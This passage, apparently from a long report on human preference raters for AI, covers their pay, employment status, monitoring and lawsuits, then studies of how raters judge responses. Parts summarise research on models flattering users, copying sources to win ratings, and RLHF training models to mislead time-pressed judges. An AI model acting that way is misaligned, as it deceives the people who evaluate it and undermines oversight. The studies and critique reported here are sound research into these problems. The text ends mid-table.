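US raters often describe their status by the tax form they receive, which is a W-2 for employees and a 1099 for independent contractors. Employees have a right to the minimum wage and, in most hourly jobs, to overtime pay. They also have workers' compensation insurance and legal protection against discrimination. Their employer withholds income tax and pays half of the tax that funds Social Security and Medicare.

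A temp normally has the same basic rights but is legally employed by a staffing firm, often with worse benefits. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, temps at GlobalLogic's subcontractors get no paid holidays or vacation, and contractors at those firms get no paid time off, not even sick leave.

An independent contractor is legally a small business selling a service. The vendor owes the agreed fee and little else, so the contractor bears the cost of a slow week, a broken laptop or an hour spent reading instructions. Contractors also pay both halves of the Social Security and Medicare tax. At $20.50 an hour, they pay about $1.30 an hour more than an employee on the same wage, before deductions. In return, a genuine contractor can turn down work, serve several clients and negotiate a price. Raters can often turn down work and can sometimes serve several clients, but the vendor usually sets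 the price.

### A survey of 160 US data workers

The most detailed recent figures on these conditions come from the study by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

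The sample is not representative. People with a grievance are more likely to see and finish a union's survey, and both organisations campaign for better conditions. The respondents also include search raters, content moderators and writers, and the results do not report separately on people who compare model responses. The answers from these 160 people are good evidence that certain practices exist at large vendors, but weak evidence of how common those practices are.

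Respondents had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% for more than three. The median for all US employees was 3.9 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Neither figure measures how long a project lasts, because a rater can stay registered with one vendor for a year and work on ten projects, or go months without any.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these into annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes that someone earning the median wage also works the median hours, every week of the year. The figure excludes income from other jobs, and 55% of respondents had at least one. Still, 25% relied on public assistance, mainly for food and healthcare, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

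| Status | Share of respondents | Median hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time employee | 36% | $21.00 |
| Part-time employee | 45% | $14.60 |
| Independent contractor | 19% | $20.50 |

Contractors seem to earn much more than part-time employees, but their median pay is based on 21 answers. They were also more likely to work without pay, and 56% received nothing for training time, compared with 10% of full-time employees. Across all respondents, 53% received nothing for taking the tests that qualify a person for a job. One worker described passing such tests on platforms including Scale AI's Outlier and then getting no work.

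Unpaid waiting lowers hourly pay further. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said their employer paid them for time without tasks. Someone with the median wage and the median paid week earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the real rate from $15 to about $13.60 an hour, and eight would reduce it to about $11.80. Both are below the minimum wage at the time in Missouri, $13.75, where one of the interviewed raters lived. Only 22 respondents had ever worked out their own rate with waiting included, and 73% of those believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

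Suspension can stop a rater's pay. Vendors often use software to flag people who miss a target or seem to break a rule, and 31% of respondents had been suspended, nearly always without pay. A former Outlier worker lost access for three months for "violating community guidelines". The worker emailed support and got what looked like a template reply, and the suspension ended only when a friendly manager intervened. Vendors say that they reveal little about suspensions because details would help scammers. Scams are a real problem when people work from home under names that are hard to verify, but without those details an honest rater cannot contest a mistake.

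Some raters also see disturbing material. Seventy per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% believed they would lose their job if they refused to sign, and 62% had no mental health support from their employer.

Several of the study's figures differ between its summary and body, or within the body. Contractors make up 23% of respondents in one passage and 19% in another. The share who worry about meeting their financial responsibilities is 86% in the summary, but the detailed answers, 63% "often" and 26% "sometimes", add up to 89%. The study also describes the 31% who had experienced suspension as "nearly a quarter". These errors barely affect the conclusions, but a discrepancy about training matters more. According to the summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks for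 which they lack adequate training. In the body, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, a total of 83%. The summary's figure seems to include everyone except the 13% who answered "never". The share who faced the problem several times a week or more was 46%, which is still high.

### What raters earn

Job adverts suggest that specialists can earn far more than the survey's respondents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering $400 an hour in October 2026 for a civil rights attorney to help train models. In July, Mercor advertised for experienced financial advisers at $90–150 an hour to check how a model builds portfolios, assesses risk and plans retirement withdrawals. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) notes that nobody had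 verified the advertised rate.

Pay is much lower at the other end of the range, though current figures for preference raters in poorer countries are scarce. TIME reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through the vendor Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. These workers were not comparing responses, and the figure is nearly four years old, so it is only a rough guide to the lowest pay for preference raters.

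| Work | Hourly rate | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | Advertised, 2026 |
| Financial adviser, Mercor | $90–150 | Advertised, 2026 |
| GlobalLogic's own raters | $28–32 | Workers' accounts, 2025 |
| GlobalLogic's agency raters | $18–22 | Workers' accounts, 2025 |
| US data workers in the union survey | $15 (median) | Self-reported, 2025 |
| Kenyan text labellers, Sama | About $1.32–2 | Take-home pay reported by TIME, 2023 |

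An advertised rate doesn't show how much raters earn, because it leaves out how many people get the job, how many hours they receive and how long the rate lasts. Mercor's total payments to contractors allow a rough estimate of average earnings. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* put them at over $1.5 million a day in late 2025, and The Star's figure for 2026 was over $4 million. If about 30,000 people work on the platform each week, as Mercor says, $4 million a day comes to around $930 each per week. That is about twice the weekly pay of the typical survey respondent, but someone on $100 an hour would earn it in little more than nine hours. Either many Mercor contractors earn well below the specialist rates or they get few hours at them. The average doesn't show how unevenly the money is spread, and the payment and workforce figures may not come from the same month.

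Some vendors pay by the task instead. A journalist who did annotation for the vendor Invisible Technologies told the Reuters Institute, in *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, that she earned more the more tasks she completed and that competing for assignments was exhausting. Fast workers can earn more than the hourly rate this way, but difficult items lower a worker's earnings because they take longer.

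### Projects that end without notice

Katya, the former content marketer who wrote rubrics for Mercor, found her first project there enjoyable and well paid. According to the English original of Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), she had signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to pay the first and last month's rent on a flat.

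Several days after that, at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, Mercor emailed Katya another offer, with an introductory video call starting in 45 minutes if she signed. She accepted because she had just seen how quickly work could disappear, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake. The project had too few tasks for its workers. Managers would announce on Slack that new tasks would arrive in half an hour, and everyone would rush to claim them before they ran out. A third project resembled the first, except that Katya also had to find prompts that made the model fail, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

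Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, and nearly all said that as Mercor projects went on, demands rose, time limits got shorter and pay fell. A television writer quoted by Longreads (2026) described projects ending suddenly, with the task screen, Slack channel and shared documents all disappearing without a message.

The largest documented case is Musen, a Mercor project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at its peak. Its workers tagged the content of Instagram videos, a different task from preference labelling, for $21 an hour. Managers had told them the project would last at least until the end of 2025, but Mercor closed it in early November and invited them to join a nearly identical one, Nova, at $16. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, Mercor justified the lower rate by promising a steadier supply of tasks and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone who had worked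 30 hours a week on Musen would need to work more than 39 on Nova to earn the same. According to dev.ua, a Mercor representative called the reported information "inaccurate" without identifying an error, and said the company openly tells people that the work is temporary.

Katya's contract may well have said the same. But a rater who is warned that work is temporary still doesn't know whether to expect three days or three months, and the vendor may not know either. The AI company decides when it has enough data, and a project loses its purpose once the model can do the task. In a passage of the feature quoted by Longreads, Dzieza argues that any given gig will last only until machines can imitate it. If so, short projects will remain a feature of the business, even at a well-run vendor. The open question is who bears the cost of the gaps between projects, which at present falls mostly on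 raters.

### Time limits and unclear targets

Many vendors set an average estimated time, or AET, for each type of task. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet an AET, and more than half of those said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A third reported skipping tasks or passing them on every week for this reason.

GlobalLogic raters told the Guardian in 2025 that the time allowed for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, and WIRED reported limits of about five minutes the same month. Reading two 500-word responses once takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, which leaves 26 minutes to check facts and decide under a 30-minute limit, 11 under a 15-minute limit and less than one under a five-minute limit. Checking was already limited for Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked,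 and ‘scared’* describes 2023 guidelines that let raters judge Bard's answers from their own knowledge or a quick web search, without a rigorous fact check, and a training example that concerned doses of a blood pressure drug.

Pay for tasks that run over the time limit varies. A Telus worker said that the company pays only for the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earns five minutes' pay. A former Outlier worker said that tasks on some projects expire and pay nothing. That worker also had two-hour tasks that required making a model misbehave, which paid nothing if the model did not misbehave, however skilful the attempts.

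These rules encourage people to hide how long the work takes. Chris, a television producer who joined Mercor, told Dzieza that software called Insightful tracked his time to the second and that colleagues who admitted on Slack to overrunning were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions, and he kept working without pay after he passed the target. Another Mercor worker, whose target fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, turned to chatbots for help. Vendors say they need the software to record hours correctly and to stop this kind of cheating. But if raters do part of a task off the clock, the vendor's records will make the target look realistic, and a manager who relies on them will have a reason to cut it again.

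Raters have to meet other targets besides speed, and these are often unclear. Only 14% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey thought their employer had made completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy with almost no training and with guidelines that did not cover many of the responses that came up. Trained raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time on InstructGPT's comparisons, so nobody could reach 97% on similar comparisons unless the company tested only easy cases. About half of the survey's respondents called their training moderately effective, 36% called it ineffective and 15% highly effective. One fact checker described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work.

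Raters also have less freedom to refuse a task than they once did. Google used to encourage them to skip specialised responses they lacked the expertise to judge. In late 2024 it told them to rate the parts they understood instead. Many of the people interviewed believed such pressures made their ratings worse, though the survey did not measure accuracy.

### Why people stay

Many raters like the work and want to keep doing it on better terms. Respondents valued working from home, taking breaks as needed and setting their own hours. Some have few alternatives. About a third of respondents reported a disability, and others were caring for children or relatives. A Cynet worker on Google projects had left a campus job after catching COVID three times, with worse lasting symptoms each time. Remote rating removes the commute and the risk of infection at work, but a strict timer can exclude the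 same people again. Of 42 respondents who answered as disabled workers, only three had any formal adjustment to their job.

How flexible the hours are depends on the supply of tasks. A rater with a steady queue can work while a child is asleep. If tasks appear without warning and disappear within minutes, the rater can ignore them but has to watch for them all evening to earn anything. Mimi, a screenwriter and single parent on a Mercor project, told Dzieza about the strain of new tasks arriving at seven in the evening, just as her son came home.

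Collective pressure has improved some jobs. Google's search raters won their first raise in 2023, which took the lowest-paid from $10 an hour to $14. Organising is harder for people who work alone, under code names, for a client their contract forbids them to identify. When Mercor moved the Musen workers to Nova, it also removed the support and social channels, and workers could no longer message one another.

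### Lawsuits over employment status

The contract's label does not settle whether someone is an independent contractor. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three parts of its "ABC test":

- **A:** the worker is free from the company's control and direction, in practice as well as on paper
- **B:** the work falls outside the company's usual business
- **C:** the worker has an established, independent business of the same kind

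Part B is difficult to prove for a vendor that sells labelled data and treats its labellers as outside businesses. Time limits, monitoring and fixed rates also make part A harder to prove.

Steve McKinney, who had worked for Scale AI, brought such a case in San Francisco in December 2024. The complaint alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved people to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* presents the payment as a sign of how hard the ABC test is for such companies to pass. The firm represents workers and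 uses the article to seek clients, but its reading of part B is persuasive. But Scale settled without admitting liability, so the case leaves no ruling that other raters can rely on.

Mercor faces a similar claim in Texas, where California's test does not apply. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that a proposed class action filed on 8 May 2026 accuses the company of misclassifying more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor asked the judge in June to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*. In arbitration a private decision-maker replaces the court, and many agreements require each worker to bring a separate claim. Few people would do that over a few hundred dollars of unpaid time, so the ruling on arbitration could matter more than the strength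 of the case. Other suits by AI trainers were pending in California in July, and Kartikey Pradhan, a partner at the law firm Kaufman Dolowich (2026), expected such claims to gain traction there.

### European rules

In Europe, the most prominent recent dispute is about surveillance. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria (Euronews, *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?*, 2026). The complaints challenge the platform's screen monitoring and biometric identity checks under the EU's data protection law. Scale AI rejected the allegations a day later, saying that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. As of 3 November, regulators had not found any wrongdoing (Popular AI, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, 2026). The workers' agreement may not be enough, because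 European regulators doubt that consent is free when someone would lose their work by refusing.

The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls and directs the work. It is then up to the platform to prove otherwise. The directive covers online tasks as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to work done in the EU even if the platform is based elsewhere. A vendor that assigns tasks and monitors raters through software would probably be covered, although each country decides which facts count as control.

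Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there has been almost no time to test it on raters. Because a directive binds governments, a rater in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot enforce it against a private vendor. Where it applies, its rules on account closures may help raters sooner than the presumption of employment, because those rules also protect independent contractors. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give its reasons in writing. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply, whereas the Outlier worker in the American survey waited three months.

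## How does a rater decide which response is better?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight will be fine if they reheat it until it steams. Response A begins "Yes, that's safe", explains that thorough heating kills the bacteria that cause food poisoning, and then gives a bulleted list of tips for reheating rice. Response B suggests, in two plain sentences, throwing the rice away because bacteria "may" have left a toxin that heat "probably" won't remove.

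Response A is wrong. *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium common in rice, forms spores that survive cooking. At room temperature the bacteria can multiply and produce a toxin that survives reheating. A rater who doesn't know this sees that Response A is longer, neater and more confident than the other response, which is short and hesitant, and that it gives the answer the user hoped for.

### One judgement, step by step

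The rater begins with the project's instructions, which explain what "better" means. If the rater knows that A is wrong, it hardly matters whether the instructions put helpfulness or truthfulness first, because advice that could make someone ill isn't helpful either. The order matters more if the rater is only unsure about A. If helpfulness comes first, as it did for InstructGPT's training labels, A's full and direct answer counts strongly in its favour, but if truthfulness comes first, the rater's doubt is a reason to check A or choose B.

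After reading both responses, the rater decides what to check. A quick search would settle the question about rice, but most responses are harder to verify. A 500-word answer can easily contain 20 factual claims, which would take 20 minutes at a minute each. Some GlobalLogic raters reported a five-minute limit, which leaves less than a minute for checking after reading two such answers, so the rater has to guess which claims to look up. A's false claim is easy to pass over because it sounds like ordinary kitchen advice. B's mention of a toxin is more surprising, and a rater who looks it up will also discover A's mistake.

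The rater then chooses a response based on what they have found, and sometimes also marks how much better it is than the other. They may have weighed competing qualities or kept a first impression they found no reason to change, but the label looks the same either way.

Researchers have only recently begun to record what people look at before they choose. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators uncover the text bit by bit with the mouse cursor, which shows what they re-read and what they skip. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) uses eye-tracking to compare how people read preferred and rejected responses, but only for responses that volunteers had ranked far apart. Reading patterns may differ when two responses are close in quality. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) records gaze and mouse movements while people question chatbots and then score or compare the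 answers. Participants are asked to spend at least 90 seconds on this last step, whereas contract raters usually have a time limit. Most of the evidence about what sways raters comes from simpler experiments that change one feature of a response and test whether judgements change.

### Confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Its subjects were crowd workers from Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, not contract raters producing training data.

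In the first experiment, one group of workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including false statements, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error reduced the overall score. Refusals reduced it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request reduced it much less. Workers giving an overall score may have cared about accuracy but missed some factual errors, because they had no instruction to look for errors.

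The experiment also included an attention check, in which workers saw a response that the model had written for a different request. They correctly rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though answering the wrong question does not make a text less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers first form a general opinion of a response, which then affects how they judge each quality. If so, asking raters to score accuracy on its own won't fully remove the influence of their overall impression.

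In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the workers' error counts with their own careful check of 300 examples for each type of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in normal ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Hosking and colleagues observed that cautious responses tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

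The researchers acknowledge that their own counts are not a neutral standard, because they could see the tone of each response and had a hypothesis about it. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it would work against B in our example, whose "may" and "probably" are accurate. The study also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a response seemed and its overall score, but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may be more assertive.

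### Agreement with the user

Raters may prefer a response partly because it agrees with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined whether labels from Anthropic's contract raters could be a source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. More truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

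The same researchers ran an experiment with crowd workers on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, workers compared a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with a response that agreed with it. To make the second response as persuasive as they could, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Workers could not use the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

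These workers were judging a reply to somebody else, so when they chose the wrong answer, it had probably convinced them rather than flattered them. A rater who enjoys agreement may need clearer instructions, but one who has been convinced by a false argument needs knowledge or a way to check it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from Meta, separates cases in which the user was right from cases in which the user was wrong. It examined three sets of human preferences. Anthropic's came from contract raters playing the part of the user, Chatbot Arena's from members of the public voting on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment's from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response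 agreed more, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Comparisons | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a correct factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, raters slightly favour responses that agree with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, with no difference in the rest. Much of this preference is harmless, because a good response should agree with a user who is right. Anthropic's raters favoured agreement much less when the user had made an invalid moral claim or when the stakes were high, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters favoured it more in those cases.

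One plausible reason is that a contract rater has no stake in a stranger's quarrel, while a member of the public may be asking about their own. But the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that responded, so the comparison cannot isolate the rater's role. The grader also adds some uncertainty because it makes errors, although it matched human labels about 92% of the time in validation. Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that raters in general reward flattery. They also suggest that replacing contract raters with users' votes, as some companies partly do, could make the problem worse.

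### Length, layout and position

Length and quality are hard to separate, as they were in the legal work that Yang and colleagues studied. In OpenAI's project on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues limited the problem by using only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The trained models still learned to write summaries towards the longer end of that range. Contract raters preferred the best model's summaries to the Reddit users' own about 70% of the time, or roughly 65% after adjusting for length, so length explained part of the preference but not most of it. Whether the raters were wrong to favour longer summaries depends on how much brevity matters, which the task left partly open.

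There is little recent evidence on how layout affects human raters. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared human and machine preferences on 30 pairs in which one response used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullets and bold type. Two human annotators chose the formatted version in 57% of their 60 verdicts, or about 34, and coin tosses would produce at least that many roughly 18% of the time. Four of the five LLM judges chose the formatted version almost every time. The sample is too small to show whether people slightly prefer markdown or have no preference, but the two annotators clearly favoured it less than those four models did.

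The effect of a response's position on the screen is easier to deal with. If a rater cannot decide on 20% of pairs and always clicks the left-hand response in those cases, a new model that is always shown on the left will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good model, instead of 50%. Shuffling the positions removes this false advantage from the average, but the 20% of labels that depended on position are still no better than coin tosses.

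A company cannot remove the effects of length, layout or tone by shuffling the responses, because these features are part of the responses themselves. If raters reward a particular length, layout or tone, a model can learn to produce it.

### A model that learned to copy

This appears to have happened in one of OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Contract raters from Scale AI saw four summaries at a time and picked the best. After the model was trained on 60,000 of these choices, the raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit.

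The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. These made up 98% of the sentences in its news summaries and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries. It chose sensibly where to copy from, skipping greetings and other unhelpful openings, but raters slightly preferred the even simpler method of taking the first three sentences of the text.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the raters were following incomplete instructions, which required them to penalise inaccuracy but did not cover copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 29 of the model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. For a conventionally trained model, which paraphrased more, the figures were 19 and 8.

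The second explanation is that some raters used copied text as a shortcut for judging accuracy. Checking a summary against a long article takes time, but a sentence copied from the article is quick to spot and almost certainly true. Ziegler and colleagues thought this helped to explain why raters preferred copied text even to human-written summaries. They inferred the shortcut from the results and did not observe raters using it. They also admitted that they did not detect the problem in time, partly because labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, which made quality control harder.

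### Judging correctness against the clock

A shortcut is more dangerous when it stops working and the rater doesn't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval could make a model's mistakes harder to catch. People judged whether answers from the model before and after RLHF were correct, without knowing which version they were seeing. They judged one answer at a time rather than comparing two, so the task resembles the fact-checking part of a rater's work.

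In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They were hired much as contract raters are, but for a study. They had three minutes for each question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, the participants were ten computing and engineering students, who were ordinary study participants rather than contract raters. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

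The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. Each row of the table compares the same kind of judgement before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
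|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people judging the reading task did worse than they would have by guessing. They used the full three minutes with both versions, so they were not putting in less effort. The students spent slightly longer on the retrained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original's (540 seconds).

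The written comments give some idea of what went wrong. One answer about scientific publishing included an invented quotation full of economic statistics, and a rater who accepted the answer cited those statistics as a reason. Other answers gave consistent arguments for a wrong conclusion, whereas the original model had often contradicted itself and so revealed the error. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on tests. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the student tried.

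Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code and published a critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given no passage at all. A language model trained under those conditions can learn to give answers that sound right but can hardly learn to give correct ones. The software also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

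Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version of the reading task with the full passages, a newer language model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues defended withholding the full passages as part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full text either, but the critics reply that those judges had other help.

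The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the findings about the people less, because they did have the passage in front of them, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. However the misleading answers arose, people with three minutes and a financial incentive accepted about two thirds of them. Even before RLHF, more than 40% of their judgements on the reading task were wrong. Nobody tested the same people with 30 minutes, so it is unclear how many of these errors were due to the time limit and how many to the difficulty of the questions.

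Better tools may help where more time isn't available. In a test reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people relabelled pairs that already had verified human labels. Without language models to help with fact-checking or subject knowledge, they matched 81% of the labels on objective tasks, while a process that combined people with a language model matched 87%. On more subjective tasks, the figures were 76% and 77%. A project that forbids raters from using language models therefore takes away a tool that could catch errors like the one about rice.

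### How instructions and screens change the judgement

In OpenAI's next summarising project, contract raters read each summary before they saw the original post and wrote down what they thought the summary meant, which Stiennon and colleagues called a "naive interpretation". A rater who had already read the post would fill gaps in the summary without noticing, but its intended readers could not, because they would not have read the post.

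One of their published examples shows how this could work. A pet owner writes that fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments and that only a drug called Comfortis still works, but worries about its side effects. One summary says that fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis". A rater who reads the post first knows about the side effects, and may read that worry into the summary's request for something that won't harm the dogs. A rater who reads the summary first will write that the drug has stopped working, then open the post and find the opposite, which should make the summary's error easier to notice.

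Stiennon and colleagues said the step helped to reveal ambiguities, based on their experience of using it and not on a controlled comparison. The step also takes time, but they paid raters by the hour, so raters lost no money by doing it properly. A project with a tight time target would have a reason to drop it.

Written criteria affect the result too. The project's instructions gave more weight to clarity and accuracy than to brevity and style. In a separate task, raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 and could give no more than 5 for accuracy if a summary contained anything the post didn't support. Such a rule limits how far good writing can make up for a false statement. In our example, a similar cap would limit A's accuracy score, but only if the rater found the error.

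Researchers can also ask raters to give less weight to some qualities. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, they asked raters to care less about whether sentences flowed smoothly. They did this because the human-written news summaries had originally been bullet points, and raters would otherwise have marked them down for their format.

A more elaborate screen does not always help. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) tested two screens with six trained annotators at Google, who were in-house staff paid a daily rate, not contract raters from a vendor. On the old screen, the annotators chose the best of five summaries. On the new one, they could click a word to highlight it wherever it appeared in the article and summaries, which was meant to speed up checking, and they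 ranked as many of the best summaries as they wished. Each version covered 500 documents, with three annotators per document.

The annotators took longer with the new screen, and their average agreement on which summary was best fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46. The experiment changed the tool and the task together, so highlighting may not have caused the drop. Ranking several summaries is harder than choosing one, and the annotators had used the old screen for at least six months. Kappa rose back to 0.52 over the last 100 judgements, which suggests that lack of practice explained part of the drop. Lower agreement also doesn't prove that the judgements were worse, because the study had no independent measure of which summary was best.

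The new screen recorded how often annotators changed their first choice before submitting it, and these changes were related to how much the annotators agreed with each other. An ordinary preference label doesn't include that sign of doubt. All six annotators told the researchers that highlighting was useful, but the recordings showed that one of them had never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suggested that people may have felt obliged to praise the tool to keep their jobs.

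## How often do two raters agree, and why do they disagree?

Two raters who independently choose the better of two responses usually agree in about 60–80% of cases, compared with 50% if they chose at random. OpenAI collected only one label for most of its summary comparisons, and its raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, so a different rater would have reversed more than a quarter of those labels.

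Agreement scores corrected for chance vary far more, from 0.27 to 0.89 for similar-looking tasks. Much of that range comes from how researchers filtered the ratings afterwards, such as by dropping ties or removing contested comparisons.

### Measured agreement

The figures up to 2022 come from the OpenAI and Anthropic projects. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions.

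Two Nvidia datasets from 2024 cover the same responses. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 US raters from Scale AI scored the responses one at a time. The raters then chose between paired responses, and Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published those choices in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A third 2024 dataset, MultiPref, has four judgements on each of 10,461 comparisons. Its 227 raters were a mix of crowd workers and people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

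Nvidia removed contested items from HelpSteer2 before releasing it. For *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and calculated agreement with the contested items included.

Recent figures for contract raters are scarce, apart from those for HelpSteer3. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied 33 computing students, and *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used 468 crowd workers from Prolific. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six annotators judge 120 pairs of answers. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, hired 46 contractors, but to grade search results, a related but different task.

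In the table, an asterisk marks a Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which is calculated from the percentage agreement and the number of options. The other values in the last column are published kappas or alphas. The rows before 2025 are of historical interest, since they cover ratings of responses from much weaker models than today's.

| Study | Task | Raters | Scale and ties | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
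|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2025** | | | | | |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Best of four texts | Contract raters | Four options, no tie | 38% (style), 46% (summaries) | 0.17, 0.28* |
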